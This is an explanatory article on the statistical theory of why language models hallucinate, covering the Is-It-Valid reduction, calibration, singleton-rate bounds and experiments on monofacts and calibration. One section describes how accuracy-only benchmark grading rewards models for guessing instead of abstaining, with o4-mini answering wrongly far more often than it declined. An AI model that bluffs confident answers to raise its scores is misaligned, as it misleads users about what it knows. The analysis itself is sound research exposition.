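# The statistical account by Ofir Nachum and coauthors of why pretraining produces hallucinations

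## What the paper sets out to explain

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of writing. Some of the text it produces is fluent and believable but false, and researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explained statistically where they come from. They argue that pretraining, the first stage of training, would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true, because producing only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid.

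In their first example, from May 2025, Nachum and his coauthors asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with some 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the coauthors. They told it to reply in day-and-month form only "if you know". Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. They also asked three systems, without web search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. The systems gave three different titles, all wrong, with the years 2002, 2005 and 2007. Carnegie Mellon awarded the degree in 2001, and only ChatGPT named the right university. All these answers have the form of a correct one, so a reader who doesn't already know the fact cannot spot the mistake.

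### The authors and the paper's history

Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, when the paper appeared in September 2025. The fourth author, Santosh Vempala, is a professor of computing at Georgia Tech who works on algorithms and high-dimensional geometry. The computer science bibliography dblp lists several earlier publications by Nachum on reinforcement learning, the training of programs by reward. The paper lists its authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what. Georgia Tech's *From Socrates to ChatGPT* calls Kalai the lead author, but neither the paper nor OpenAI's announcement credits any part of the argument to a particular author.

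The work grew out of a narrower theorem about facts that follow no pattern, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2023 in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. In 2026 *Nature* published a revised version of the four-author paper under a new title, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*. The new title emphasizes the paper's second argument, which is about how developers test their models. Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* likewise describes the *Nature* study as work on the later stages of training. The paper's theorems about pretraining, the first stage, are separate from that argument.

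### Fitting a model to text

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The developer uses a large collection of text to adjust the model until the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text match, as nearly as possible, how often such pieces occur. Statisticians call this kind of task density estimation, which means estimating a distribution from a sample. The result of pretraining is a base model, which further training may turn into a chat assistant.

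Write p for the distribution from which the training text comes and p̂ for the distribution that the model has learned. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss:

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p

This loss is the average, over real texts, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each text. A real text adds almost nothing to the loss if its assigned probability is close to one, but adds a lot if that probability is tiny. A single real text with probability zero makes the loss infinite. The loss is lowest when p̂ equals p.

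The pretraining objective has no term for truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's plain-language summary of the paper, stresses that pretraining text carries no labels marking statements as true or false, and that the model gets only examples of language to match.

Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that hallucination is rooted in producing text one word at a time. On that view, a model that has begun a sentence with "Adam Kalai was born on" has to put some date next, whether or not its training supplied one. But any probability distribution over whole texts also fixes the probability of each next word given the words before it, so the word-by-word procedure is, statistically, only one way of writing the distribution down. They compare it to human speech, which is also produced one word at a time. Their analysis covers any method of fitting a distribution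 to text and does not depend on the Transformer, the network design behind most current models. OpenAI's summary is looser, since it explains the origin of hallucinations under a heading about next-word prediction, although the theorems are more general than that.

### Valid responses and errors

The theory divides a finite set of plausible texts, X, into valid responses, V, and errors, E, with no overlap between the two. A base model's error rate, err = p̂(E), is the probability that a text drawn from the model is an error.

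E includes more than hallucinations. The paper's examples of errors include a misspelled greeting, the claim that "CAT" contains a G, and a wrong birthday for an invented person. The theorem applies to any division of texts into valid ones and errors, and it becomes a statement about hallucinations when E is defined as the texts that contain at least one plausible falsehood. A biography with nine true sentences and one false one then counts as an error, just as one that is false throughout does. Some researchers prefer to define a hallucination as output that is not grounded in the training data. The result also covers that definition, because a false statement cannot be grounded in training data that contains only true ones.

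Abstentions such as "I don't know" (IDK) belong to V, the set of valid responses. Every model therefore has a valid reply to every question, which makes it harder to explain why pretraining produces hallucinations.

As a second concession, they assume that the training distribution contains no errors, p(E) = 0. Real collections of text are full of mistakes and half-truths, and a model that reproduces them will state falsehoods. By assuming clean data, they exclude this cause and ask whether any errors remain. They expect real, noisy data to push error rates higher than their bounds, but they do not prove it.

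The authors list several limitations of the two-way split. It ignores nonsense, although they show that the main theorem still holds with a third class for it. It treats a small slip and a gross fabrication alike. It also cannot handle a question whose meaning depends on something outside the conversation. For example, if a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be wrong even though nothing in the prompt or response shows it.

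### Why the claim needs a proof

Some language models make no mistakes, and three of them are easy to describe. Saying that a model is imperfect therefore doesn't fully explain why it makes mistakes.

Three example models make no errors. The first always outputs "I don't know", which counts as a valid response. In a talk on the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala used this example against a loose statement of his own theorem. He said the claim that a model unable to tell valid from invalid must hallucinate "can't be true", because such a model could always abstain. The second model recites a training document chosen at random, so its output is always valid if the training text has no errors. The third is the ideal model, p̂ = p, which reproduces the training distribution exactly and so places no probability on errors.

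The model that always abstains is useless as a description of language, because it gives probability zero to nearly every real text and so has infinite loss. The reciting model also has infinite loss, because the loss in the formula is averaged over the whole distribution p, which includes texts missing from the sample, and the model gives those texts probability zero. Its average loss on the documents it has memorised is as low as any model's can be, so developers detect this failure by measuring the loss on text kept out of training. The ideal model fits perfectly, but learning it would take a prohibitive amount of data.

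Because not every language model errs, the paper has to connect errors to how well a model fits the distribution of text. It has to show that a model that fits well, after training on a realistic amount of text, will place some probability on falsehoods.

A small calculation shows how minimizing the pretraining loss can lead to false answers. Suppose the training sample does not mention a person's birthday, but real texts about this person always give the date. A model with no information minimizes its expected loss by spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates, which gives a loss of log 365, or about 5.9 in natural logarithms. If it puts 99% of the probability on one date picked blindly, the expected loss rises to about 10.5. If it puts half on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates, the loss is about 6.6, because the real texts never contain that answer. The even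 spread has the lowest expected loss, but a model that draws its answer from it gives the wrong date 364 times out of 365.

The birthday example roughly matches this behaviour, although DeepSeek-V3 had gone through further training and so is not a pure case of a base model. The calculation is also not a proof, because it assumes that the model has no information about the date. A general argument has to cover facts about which a model has partial information, as well as errors that missing facts don't cause.

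### The thesis in words

In their general argument, the authors compare generating a valid text with classifying a given text as valid or invalid. A model that generates well has in effect classified every candidate text, since it has to give substantial probability to the valid ones and little to the rest. Generation is therefore at least as hard as classification, and whatever makes classification hard will also cause errors in generated text. The main theorem is that, apart from two correction terms, the error rate in generation is at least twice the error rate in classification.

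Relating hallucinations to classification errors is useful because statisticians have studied those errors for decades and know many of their causes. OpenAI illustrates one cause with photographs of pets. Given millions of pictures labeled "cat" or "dog", an algorithm learns to sort new pictures reliably. If the labels are instead each animal's birthday, no algorithm will succeed, however advanced, because nothing in the picture indicates the date. In text, spelling and matching parentheses follow consistent rules, and large base models seldom get them wrong. An obscure person's birthday can't be inferred from such patterns. The thesis thus explains why the same model can write faultless English and invent a date in it.

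The paper confines its claim that hallucinations are inevitable to base models. Vempala told Georgia Tech in 2026 that hallucinations are inevitable because models are calibrated to a limited dataset, while OpenAI's summary lists their inevitability among common misconceptions. The authors point out that anyone can build a system that never hallucinates by combining a calculator with a fixed database of questions and answers and having it output "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system does not try to match the distribution of text, and training after the base model can also move a model away from matching it. In the talk, Vempala saw no reason in principle why this later training could not reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

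### Why later training does not remove the errors

The paper's other argument is about why this has not happened. Developers refine a base model in a second stage, post-training, and judge the result by its scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this grading, a guess never has a lower expected score than "I don't know", and the best guess has a higher one because some answer must have a positive chance of being right. Even a blind guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%,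 answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions, so that abstaining gives a higher expected score whenever confidence falls below a known threshold. They prove only that guessing is the best policy for a test-taker under the current grading. The claim that post-training teaches models this policy is empirical, and a comparison of two models that differ in many respects cannot settle it. The pretraining theorems do not depend on this claim or on how benchmarks are scored, because they concern the base model and its fit to the training distribution.

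## From generating text to judging whether it is valid

To make the comparison between generating and classifying exact, Kalai and colleagues define a yes-or-no task, the Is-It-Valid (IIV) problem. A learner receives plausible texts, each with the label "valid" or "error", and then has to label new ones. Half of the texts come from the error-free training distribution p, so they are valid. The other half are errors, drawn uniformly at random from the set E. If |E| is the number of texts in E, the IIV distribution D is

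D(x) = p(x)/2 if x is valid

D(x) = 1/(2|E|) if x is an error

For instance, "There are 2 D's in LADDER" would have the label "valid", and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" would have the label "error". These labels make the task easier in one respect than pretraining, which has no labels.

Any language model can do the task without further training. The rule is to call a text x valid if the model gives it a probability p̂(x) above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. A uniform draw from the errors produces each one with probability 1/|E|, so the rule accepts a text when the model gives it a higher probability than the draw gives each error. The IIV misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the probability that this rule mislabels a text drawn from D, compared with 1/2 for a coin toss.

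The general version of the problem includes prompts, since people mostly use language models by prompting them. Each prompt c comes from a distribution μ and has its own set of valid responses, V_c, and errors, E_c. The texts to classify are now prompt-response pairs. For the erroneous half of D, one draws a prompt from μ and then a random response from E_c. The threshold becomes 1/min|E_c|, where the minimum is over all prompts, so that the same threshold applies to every prompt.

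### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 holds for any error-free training distribution and any base model:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

Here err is the model's error rate and δ is the calibration gap. Let T be the set of outputs whose probability under the model exceeds the threshold. Then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the absolute difference between how often the model produces such outputs and how often they occur in the training distribution.

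The proof is short. Write K for min|E_c| and k for max|V_c|, and treat the outputs above and below the threshold 1/K separately.

Above the threshold, the classifier's only mistakes are errors that it accepts as valid. D gives each such error r, for a prompt c, probability μ(c)/(2|E_c|), which is at most μ(c)/(2K). The model produces it with probability μ(c)·p̂(r|c), which is more than μ(c)/K because the response is above the threshold. The model therefore produces each of these errors with at least twice the probability that D gives it. Summing over these errors shows that the model's error rate above the threshold is at least twice the classifier's.

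Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid responses it rejects. D gives valid responses half of their training probability, so the share of the training distribution below the threshold is exactly twice the weight of these mistakes. By the definition of δ, the model's own share below the threshold is smaller than this by at most δ. Valid responses there have a total probability of at most k/K under the model, because each prompt has at most k valid responses and each one below the threshold has probability at most 1/K. The rest of the model's share consists of errors, so its error rate below the threshold is at least twice the classifier's, minus k/K and minus δ. Adding the bounds for the parts above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

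The factor 2 comes from the even mixture in D, which halves the weight of every text. The factor could hardly be larger, because err_iiv can be close to 1/2 for facts that nobody could learn, and err cannot exceed 1. The ratio k/K accounts for valid responses to which the model assigns low probability. It is computed from the worst case over all prompts, so a single true-or-false question, which has only one wrong answer, raises the ratio to at least 1 and makes the bound uninformative. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

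The proof needs the term δ only when the model puts less probability below the threshold than the training distribution does. Otherwise, nothing has to be subtracted. A calibration gap therefore weakens the bound only when the model is overconfident, meaning that it produces outputs above the threshold more often than they occur in the training distribution.

The rate err_iiv is the error rate of the classifier made from the model itself. The theorem holds even if a better classifier exists. The argument that errors are unavoidable applies where no classifier can do well, as with birthdays missing from the training data, because the model's own classifier can't do well there either.

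### Birthdays as an example

Suppose every prompt asks for one person's birthday in a fixed format. With 365 possible dates, each prompt has 364 possible errors and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know" (IDK). The training distribution always gives the right date. The training sample covers people who account for 80% of the prompts, by probability, and omits the others.

Model A gives the right date for everyone in the sample and spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates for everyone else. Each of these dates has probability 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels them all as errors. The classifier is wrong only about the true dates of the unseen people. These make up 20% of the training distribution and hence 10% of D, so err_iiv = 0.1. The outputs above the threshold are the right dates of the people in the sample, which have probability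 0.8 under both the model and the training distribution, so δ = 0. The bound is 0.2 − 2/364, or about 0.195. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199, so the bound is almost exact.

Model B differs only in that it outputs IDK for the unseen people, and it makes no errors. The classifier still rejects the true dates for those people, so err_iiv is again 0.1, but IDK is now above the threshold. The model puts a total probability of 1 on responses above the threshold, while the training distribution, which never abstains, puts 0.8 on them. That gives δ = 0.2, and the bound falls just below zero.

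Another model, Model C, blindly picks one date for each unseen person and gives it with certainty. It also has a large δ, because its picks seldom match the training distribution.

| Model | Output for unseen people | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any of 365 dates, equally likely | 0.1 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.199 |
| B | IDK | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.005 | 0 |
| C | One blind guess, with certainty | 0.1 | 0.199 | −0.005 | 0.199 |

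Models B and C have almost the same bound, yet B is never wrong and C is wrong as often as A. When the calibration gap is large, the bound no longer guarantees that a model makes errors, but the model may still make them.

### Why pretraining should make the calibration gap small

So far, nothing rules out that pretraining produces Model B, which would make the theorem true but uninteresting. But we can expect something closer to Model A because δ is tied to the loss that pretraining minimises.

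Multiply the model's probability for every output in T by a positive number s, and then rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to one. Without prompts, the loss of the altered model p̂_s is

L(p̂_s) = L(p̂) − p(T)·log s + log(1 − p̂(T) + s·p̂(T))

The middle term appears because a text drawn from p falls in T with probability p(T), and the last term comes from the rescaling. At s = 1, the derivative with respect to s is p̂(T) − p(T), whose absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, some small change in s lowers the loss, so the model is not at a minimum. With prompts, rescaling the responses to each prompt separately gives the same result.

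For example, a model halfway between A and B gives IDK with probability 1/2 for unseen people and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the dates. It errs on about 10% of prompts, δ is 0.1, and the bound is about 0.095. IDK is the only output above the threshold for these people, so lowering s moves probability from IDK to the dates. As in the earlier birthday calculation, this lowers the loss, from 1.32 towards 1.18 as s approaches zero. At that limit the model becomes Model A, and its error rate doubles to about 20%.

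The argument requires the model to be flexible enough to approximate the rescaling, a condition Kalai and colleagues state. It is also limited because training minimises the loss on a sample, not on the whole distribution. For example, the reciting model described earlier has no slope in this direction on its training documents but can still have a large δ on fresh text. In principle, an auditor can measure δ by comparing how often real texts and the model's own outputs exceed the threshold. This is easy for birthdays, but the threshold for essays is unknown because nobody can count the possible errors.

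A small δ is also a much weaker property than calibration in the usual sense. The statistician A. P. Dawid proposed in 1982 that a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and so on. δ compares the model with reality at only one threshold. Even a model that gives every plausible text the same probability has a δ of zero, since no text exceeds the threshold. The 2023 theorem by Kalai and Vempala used a stricter measure, which Das and Srivastava (2026) restate in *Innovation*. This measure groups texts to which the model gives equal probability, averages p within each group, and takes the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and this averaged distribution assign to any set of texts. T consists of whole groups, so δ can never exceed the 2023 measure, and the newer theorem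 subtracts less.

### Measurements of base models

As evidence that base models are calibrated, Kalai and colleagues reprint two plots from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers to four-option multiple-choice questions matched how often those answers were right, and afterwards the match was worse. The evidence comes from a single model, now several generations old, and choosing among four options is a much narrower task than writing an answer.

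Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested open answers on a larger scale. In more than 650 experiments at Apple, they tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence, so a calibrated model should be right on 70% of the questions where this share is 70%. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Size made no visible difference, even below a billion parameters.

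Many of the models with further training were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. One comparison followed a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model through its later training. The model stayed fairly well calibrated after learning to imitate example answers, which uses the same loss as pretraining, but not after additional training on human preferences between answers, which uses a different loss. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, because the versions share the same base. In a similar comparison in *SupportCal* (2026), base models were generally better calibrated than their post-trained counterparts on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions.

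The Apple researchers also address the condition about flexibility. They prove that a model is calibrated on its most likely answer, at every level of confidence, exactly when no adjustment from a certain family would reduce its loss. Each of these adjustments raises or lowers the probability of that answer depending on the model's confidence, much as s does for the outputs in T. A model that writes word by word can make such an adjustment only if it can estimate, before it starts, how likely it is to end up with that answer. They show that the adjustment takes little extra computation given these estimates. They assume that training finds every easy adjustment, and so predict that calibration should fail when a model reasons at length before answering, because it can't know at the start where the reasoning will lead. On the mathematics problems, base models that reasoned step by step were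 poorly calibrated, as predicted. They were underconfident, since the most common answer was nearly always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples.

These results concern short answers to test questions, whereas δ concerns the whole training distribution. The evidence is less favourable for long texts. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared a model's entropy, which is the average of −log p̂ over text the model generates, with its loss, which is the same average over human text. The two are equal for a calibrated model. In base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, the entropy was well above the loss, and the gap widened as the texts grew longer. On encyclopedia articles and stories, larger models were barely better than small ones. They calculate that, at a typical rate of improvement on such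 text, cutting the gap to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

This gap equals the difference between p̂ and p in how much probability lies below a threshold, added up over all possible thresholds on a logarithmic scale. δ measures the size of that difference at a single threshold. A positive gap means that, at at least some thresholds, the models produce improbable text more often than people do. This is underconfidence, for which the proof of Theorem 1 needs no correction. A positive gap doesn't determine δ at the threshold used in the theorem, but it gives no reason to think that long texts are exempt from the bound.

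Developers usually remedy such drift by suppressing low-probability words when they generate text, which is a bigger complication. This improves quality but raises the loss, as Cao and colleagues point out. Theorem 1 still applies to the resulting distribution, but the argument from the loss no longer shows that its δ is small, because minimising the loss did not produce that distribution.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

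Theorem 1 links errors to a model's fit to text, but some researchers have argued that every language model must hallucinate, however it is made. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a proof that does not involve probability. It assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function that a computer can evaluate. Under the paper's definition, a model hallucinates if, however many examples it trains on, it still answers some question incorrectly.

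Their proof relies on diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. They list all the models, in every state of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all the questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct answer to each question sᵢ as some text other than the output of hᵢ. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one question, and a variant of the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many.

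The proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable* makes the correct answers depend on the models, so it shows that each model fails in some possible world but gives no rate of failure in ours. Even infinitely many questions can be a tiny share of those that people ask. The title of a later paper, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), can be read as a reply.

Kalai and colleagues object on different grounds. Their counterexample is the system described earlier, which combines a calculator with a fixed database and otherwise abstains. Xu and colleagues had conceded that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they limit their claim to models that eventually answer some question outside their training data. They also exempt systems that use databases and other tools, because these have another source of information about the correct answers. The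 two papers therefore disagree mainly about what counts as a language model. The impossibility proof covers general problem solvers that learn only from examples, while the counterexample answers only where it is sure to be right.

In their reply, Kalai and colleagues add that a model that does not err must be miscalibrated. This is correct for facts absent from the training data, where err_iiv is bound to be high, but not in general. With err = 0, Theorem 1 gives δ ≥ 2·err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c|, so the miscalibration δ has to be large only when err_iiv is large. The ideal model p̂ = p makes no errors and has δ = 0.

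A miscalibrated model can hallucinate as much as a calibrated one, as Model C showed. In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) prove an impossibility result that does not require calibration. They show that even with entirely truthful training data and only two hypotheses to choose between, a learner cannot be guaranteed to produce a generator that never hallucinates unless it starts with assumptions that fit the facts.

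Das and Srivastava reach a related conclusion within the 2023 framework, which has no prompts. They look at the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. They assume that true statements are rare among all possible ones, and that the training data give no reason to think any unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements then puts most of it on falsehoods, and a model that concentrates on a few has no way to pick the true ones. With high probability, nearly everything new that the model produces is false, whether or not the model is calibrated. A model can avoid this only by never going beyond its training data. The second assumption is much closer to the truth for birthdays than for arithmetic. It fails wherever a rule connects unseen facts to seen ones, which is how a calculator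 can give correct sums that appear in no training text.

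## Facts seen once and the rate of hallucination

The number of errors a model makes about birthdays missing from its training data depends on how often those birthdays come up. Although nobody can list the facts missing from a body of text, the text itself provides a good estimate of how often they would come up.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose someone collects N birthday statements at random from everything people write about birthdays. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement gives a birthday that is not yet in the collection. Alan Turing estimated it by dividing the number of birthdays that appear exactly once in the collection by N, and the statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953.

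This works because each of N + 1 randomly ordered statements is equally likely to be the last. The expected share of statements that occur only once is therefore the probability that the last one matches none of the N before it, which is the expected missing mass after N draws. The argument holds for any distribution. Kalai and colleagues rely on a bound on the estimate's error by David McAllester and Luis Ortiz. With 99% probability, the estimate is within about 19 percentage points of the true missing mass for 1,000 observations, and about 0.6 points for a million.

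The estimate is a share of observations, not of distinct facts. For example, if 1,000 birthday statements mention 200 people once each and 100 people eight times each, the singletons (facts that occur once) make up 200 of the 1,000 observations, so the estimated missing mass is 20%. Singletons also make up 67% of the 300 distinct facts, but that percentage doesn't reflect how often the other 100 appear.

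Kalai and Vempala observe that in many natural datasets a constant fraction of the distinct entities appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows. More data could still help, because if new entities turn up more and more rarely, these singletons make up a shrinking share of all observations, though the decline may be slow.

### The 2023 theorem

In their 2023 paper, Kalai and Vempala turned Turing's estimate into a bound on hallucination. Their model writes documents without a prompt. They consider "factoids", which are arbitrary, plausible pieces of information that may be true or false. In one of their examples, Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria. A reader has no rule for working out whether this is true.

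They make four assumptions about factoids:

- Each document contains at most one.
- The training documents contain only true ones.
- Far more factoids are false than true.
- Given the training data, all the factoids missing from them are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability of appearing in real text.

They call the last and strongest of the four assumptions regularity. They also prove a version in which some unseen factoids can be up to r times as likely as the average, and one of the correction terms is r times as large. This version allows for facts that exclude one another. For example, a person who had lunch in one place did not have the same lunch elsewhere.

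With 99% probability, a model trained on N documents then satisfies

hallucination rate ≥ MF − Mis − 300·(number of facts)/(number of falsehoods) − 7/√N

MF is the monofact rate, the number of factoids that occur exactly once divided by N. Mis is the 2023 measure of miscalibration, which is stricter than δ.

The bound holds because the missing mass is close to MF, and a calibrated model gives unseen factoids about as much total probability as real text does. Nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods, because the model cannot identify the few unseen factoids that are true. In general, the bound cannot be much improved. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that picks an unseen factoid at random with probability MF and otherwise repeats facts from its training data. This model is nearly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is at most MF.

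The theorem also applies separately to each kind of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches report a fact found in no other post, about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunches should be hallucinations. The bound is much lower for references to books and articles, which usually appear in several places.

Das and Srivastava point out that the bound proved in 2023 depends heavily on the second half of the regularity assumption. Without it, unseen factoids are still equally likely to be true but may differ in how often they appear. The correction term in the proof then grows with N, and the bound becomes vacuous for a large enough training set. Das and Srivastava prove other bounds that do not need this assumption, and these show that more data alone cannot end hallucination as long as the model still produces statements absent from its data.

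### Prompts and abstentions

In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues derive a similar bound from Theorem 1, which makes it a consequence of the difficulty of classification. They add prompts and IDK responses, which the 2023 setting lacked. Prompts matter because a model that writes freely can keep to subjects on which it is accurate, but a user's question fixes the subject.

In their Arbitrary Facts model, each prompt c has a set R_c of possible answers, such as the 365 dates in a year. The correct answer a_c is drawn uniformly at random from R_c, independently for each prompt. Training text gives the correct answer with probability α_c and IDK with probability 1 − α_c. The valid responses are a_c and IDK, and the errors E_c are all the other answers in R_c. Each fact has only one wording.

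The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples N. An IDK response does not count as an answer, but an example with one still counts towards N.

Theorem 2 has a lower and an upper bound. Whatever algorithm produces the model, with 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

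There is also an efficient algorithm whose model is calibrated, with δ = 0, and which with 99% probability achieves

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

The error rate of the best calibrated model is therefore almost exactly the singleton rate when N is large, but the bounds are far apart when N is small. The table lists the bounds for birthdays, with 364 wrong dates per person, sr = 0.2 and δ = 0.

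| Training examples N | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on err | Upper bound for the best calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | below zero | 0.61 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

With 1,000 statements, as in the earlier count, the theorem does not guarantee any errors. At this singleton rate, the lower bound rises above zero only at about 330,000 examples. N counts prompts with their responses, not words, so a kind of fact that makes up only a small part of the training text may be too rare for the bound to be very informative.

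### Drawing the answers after training

Kalai and colleagues prove the lower bound by considering prompts that the training data do not answer. The correct answer to such a prompt is independent of the training data, so the trained model cannot depend on it. The proof can therefore treat the answer as if it were drawn at random after training, when the model and the classifier made from it are already fixed.

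Suppose this classifier accepts 73 of the 365 dates as valid for some unseen person and rejects the other 292. Because the true date is random, there is an 80% probability that the classifier wrongly rejects it. There is also a 20% probability that it accepts a randomly chosen wrong date. The Is-It-Valid task presents true answers and errors equally often, so the classifier is wrong half of the time on this person's dates, which is no better than guessing. The error rate would be the same if it accepted every date or none.

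The unanswered prompts thus add about half of the missing mass to err_iiv. Theorem 1 doubles this to the whole missing mass, which sr estimates. Besides δ, two corrections remain. The term 2/min|E_c| comes from Theorem 1, and its numerator is 2 because every prompt has two valid responses. The term with √N allows for random variation in the estimate and in the late draw of the answers.

The proof requires the answers to be independent. If one person's birthday gave information about another's, as with twins, the trained model could depend on an answer that was not in its training data.

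### Which facts the model gets wrong

The errors that the theorem predicts concern facts that are absent from the training data. Singletons, the facts that appear there exactly once, only help to estimate how often absent facts come up. Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This example can be misread as a claim that models get the singletons themselves wrong.

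The model that attains the upper bound recalls every answer in its training data and guesses evenly elsewhere, like Model A in the earlier birthday example, but it also abstains as often as real text would. In the example with 1,000 statements, it gives the right birthday for all 300 people, including the 200 singletons. It makes errors only about people who do not appear in its training data, and the estimate is that about one question in five concerns such a person. This is a share of questions, weighted by how often people ask them, rather than a share of people, so the 20% could be spread over thousands of obscure names.

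The theorem does not show that real models recall singletons this well. If they recall them less well, the resulting errors add to those the theorem predicts.

### Experiments that vary how often facts occur

Since companies seldom disclose their training data, the easiest way to test the account is to build a dataset with a known singleton rate. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, did this first for bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. Their facts were film records from the database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They used a family of heavy-tailed distributions to vary how often records were repeated, and trained each model on 10,000 records. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

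The hallucination rate changes in the direction the theory predicts, but it is well below the monofact rate. Under the bound, this is possible only if the models were also badly calibrated, and miscalibration did rise with the monofact rate. Miao and Kearns treat the inequality as a guide and do not check it strictly. They also note that models which look further back than one item memorise better and hallucinate less, so the hallucination rate depends on the model as well as the data.

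They then fine-tuned four Transformers, two T5 and two GPT-2 models, on 10,000 synthetic biographies with seven attributes each, such as birth date, college and employer. The monofact rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. At lower rates, the models again hallucinated less and learned faster.

In another set of experiments, Miao and Kearns tested the role of calibration by keeping the original monofact rate fixed and repeating a small part of the training examples, which makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts. In T5-Small, with a monofact rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy when prompted for a particular fact stayed about the same, although ordinary training would have kept improving it. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.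 Combining early and late repetition helped none of the models. GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots than T5, so the 8–10% reduction is probably more relevant. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model trained this way may bring up the repeated facts too often.

These tests used fine-tuning on small, older models with artificial facts, and they do not show how large the effect would be in pretraining. They are also not wholly independent of Kalai and Vempala, who helped develop the theory. The published article thanks both for discussions, and two of its listed reviewers, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, share their initials and employers.

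Some distortions of a model's probabilities do not reduce hallucination. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single example has much influence on the model. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles about AI products that appeared after its original training data ended. They had the fine-tuned model write such articles and checked each claim against the original. After ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of the claims were correct on average. With strict privacy, 31.6% were correct, no better than the 32.9% for a model that had never seen the articles. The noise flattened the model's distribution over next words, whereas Miao and Kearns's repetition concentrated probability on a few facts.

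The upper bound in Theorem 2 requires a learner to remember an answer after seeing it once, which the models in the privacy experiment could not do. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. For such a model, a singleton is hardly different from a missing fact, so the model's error rate should be higher than the singleton rate suggests.

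A high singleton rate can also have a benefit. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2023 assumptions leave almost no room for true statements outside the training data, because they give every unseen statement the same very low chance of being true. In science, some unseen statements are much more plausible than others. They call these more plausible statements the frontier, and show that a model which generates statements from it must produce truths and falsehoods in proportion to how common each is there. If every statement on the frontier has an even chance of being true, they expect one discovery for each hallucination.

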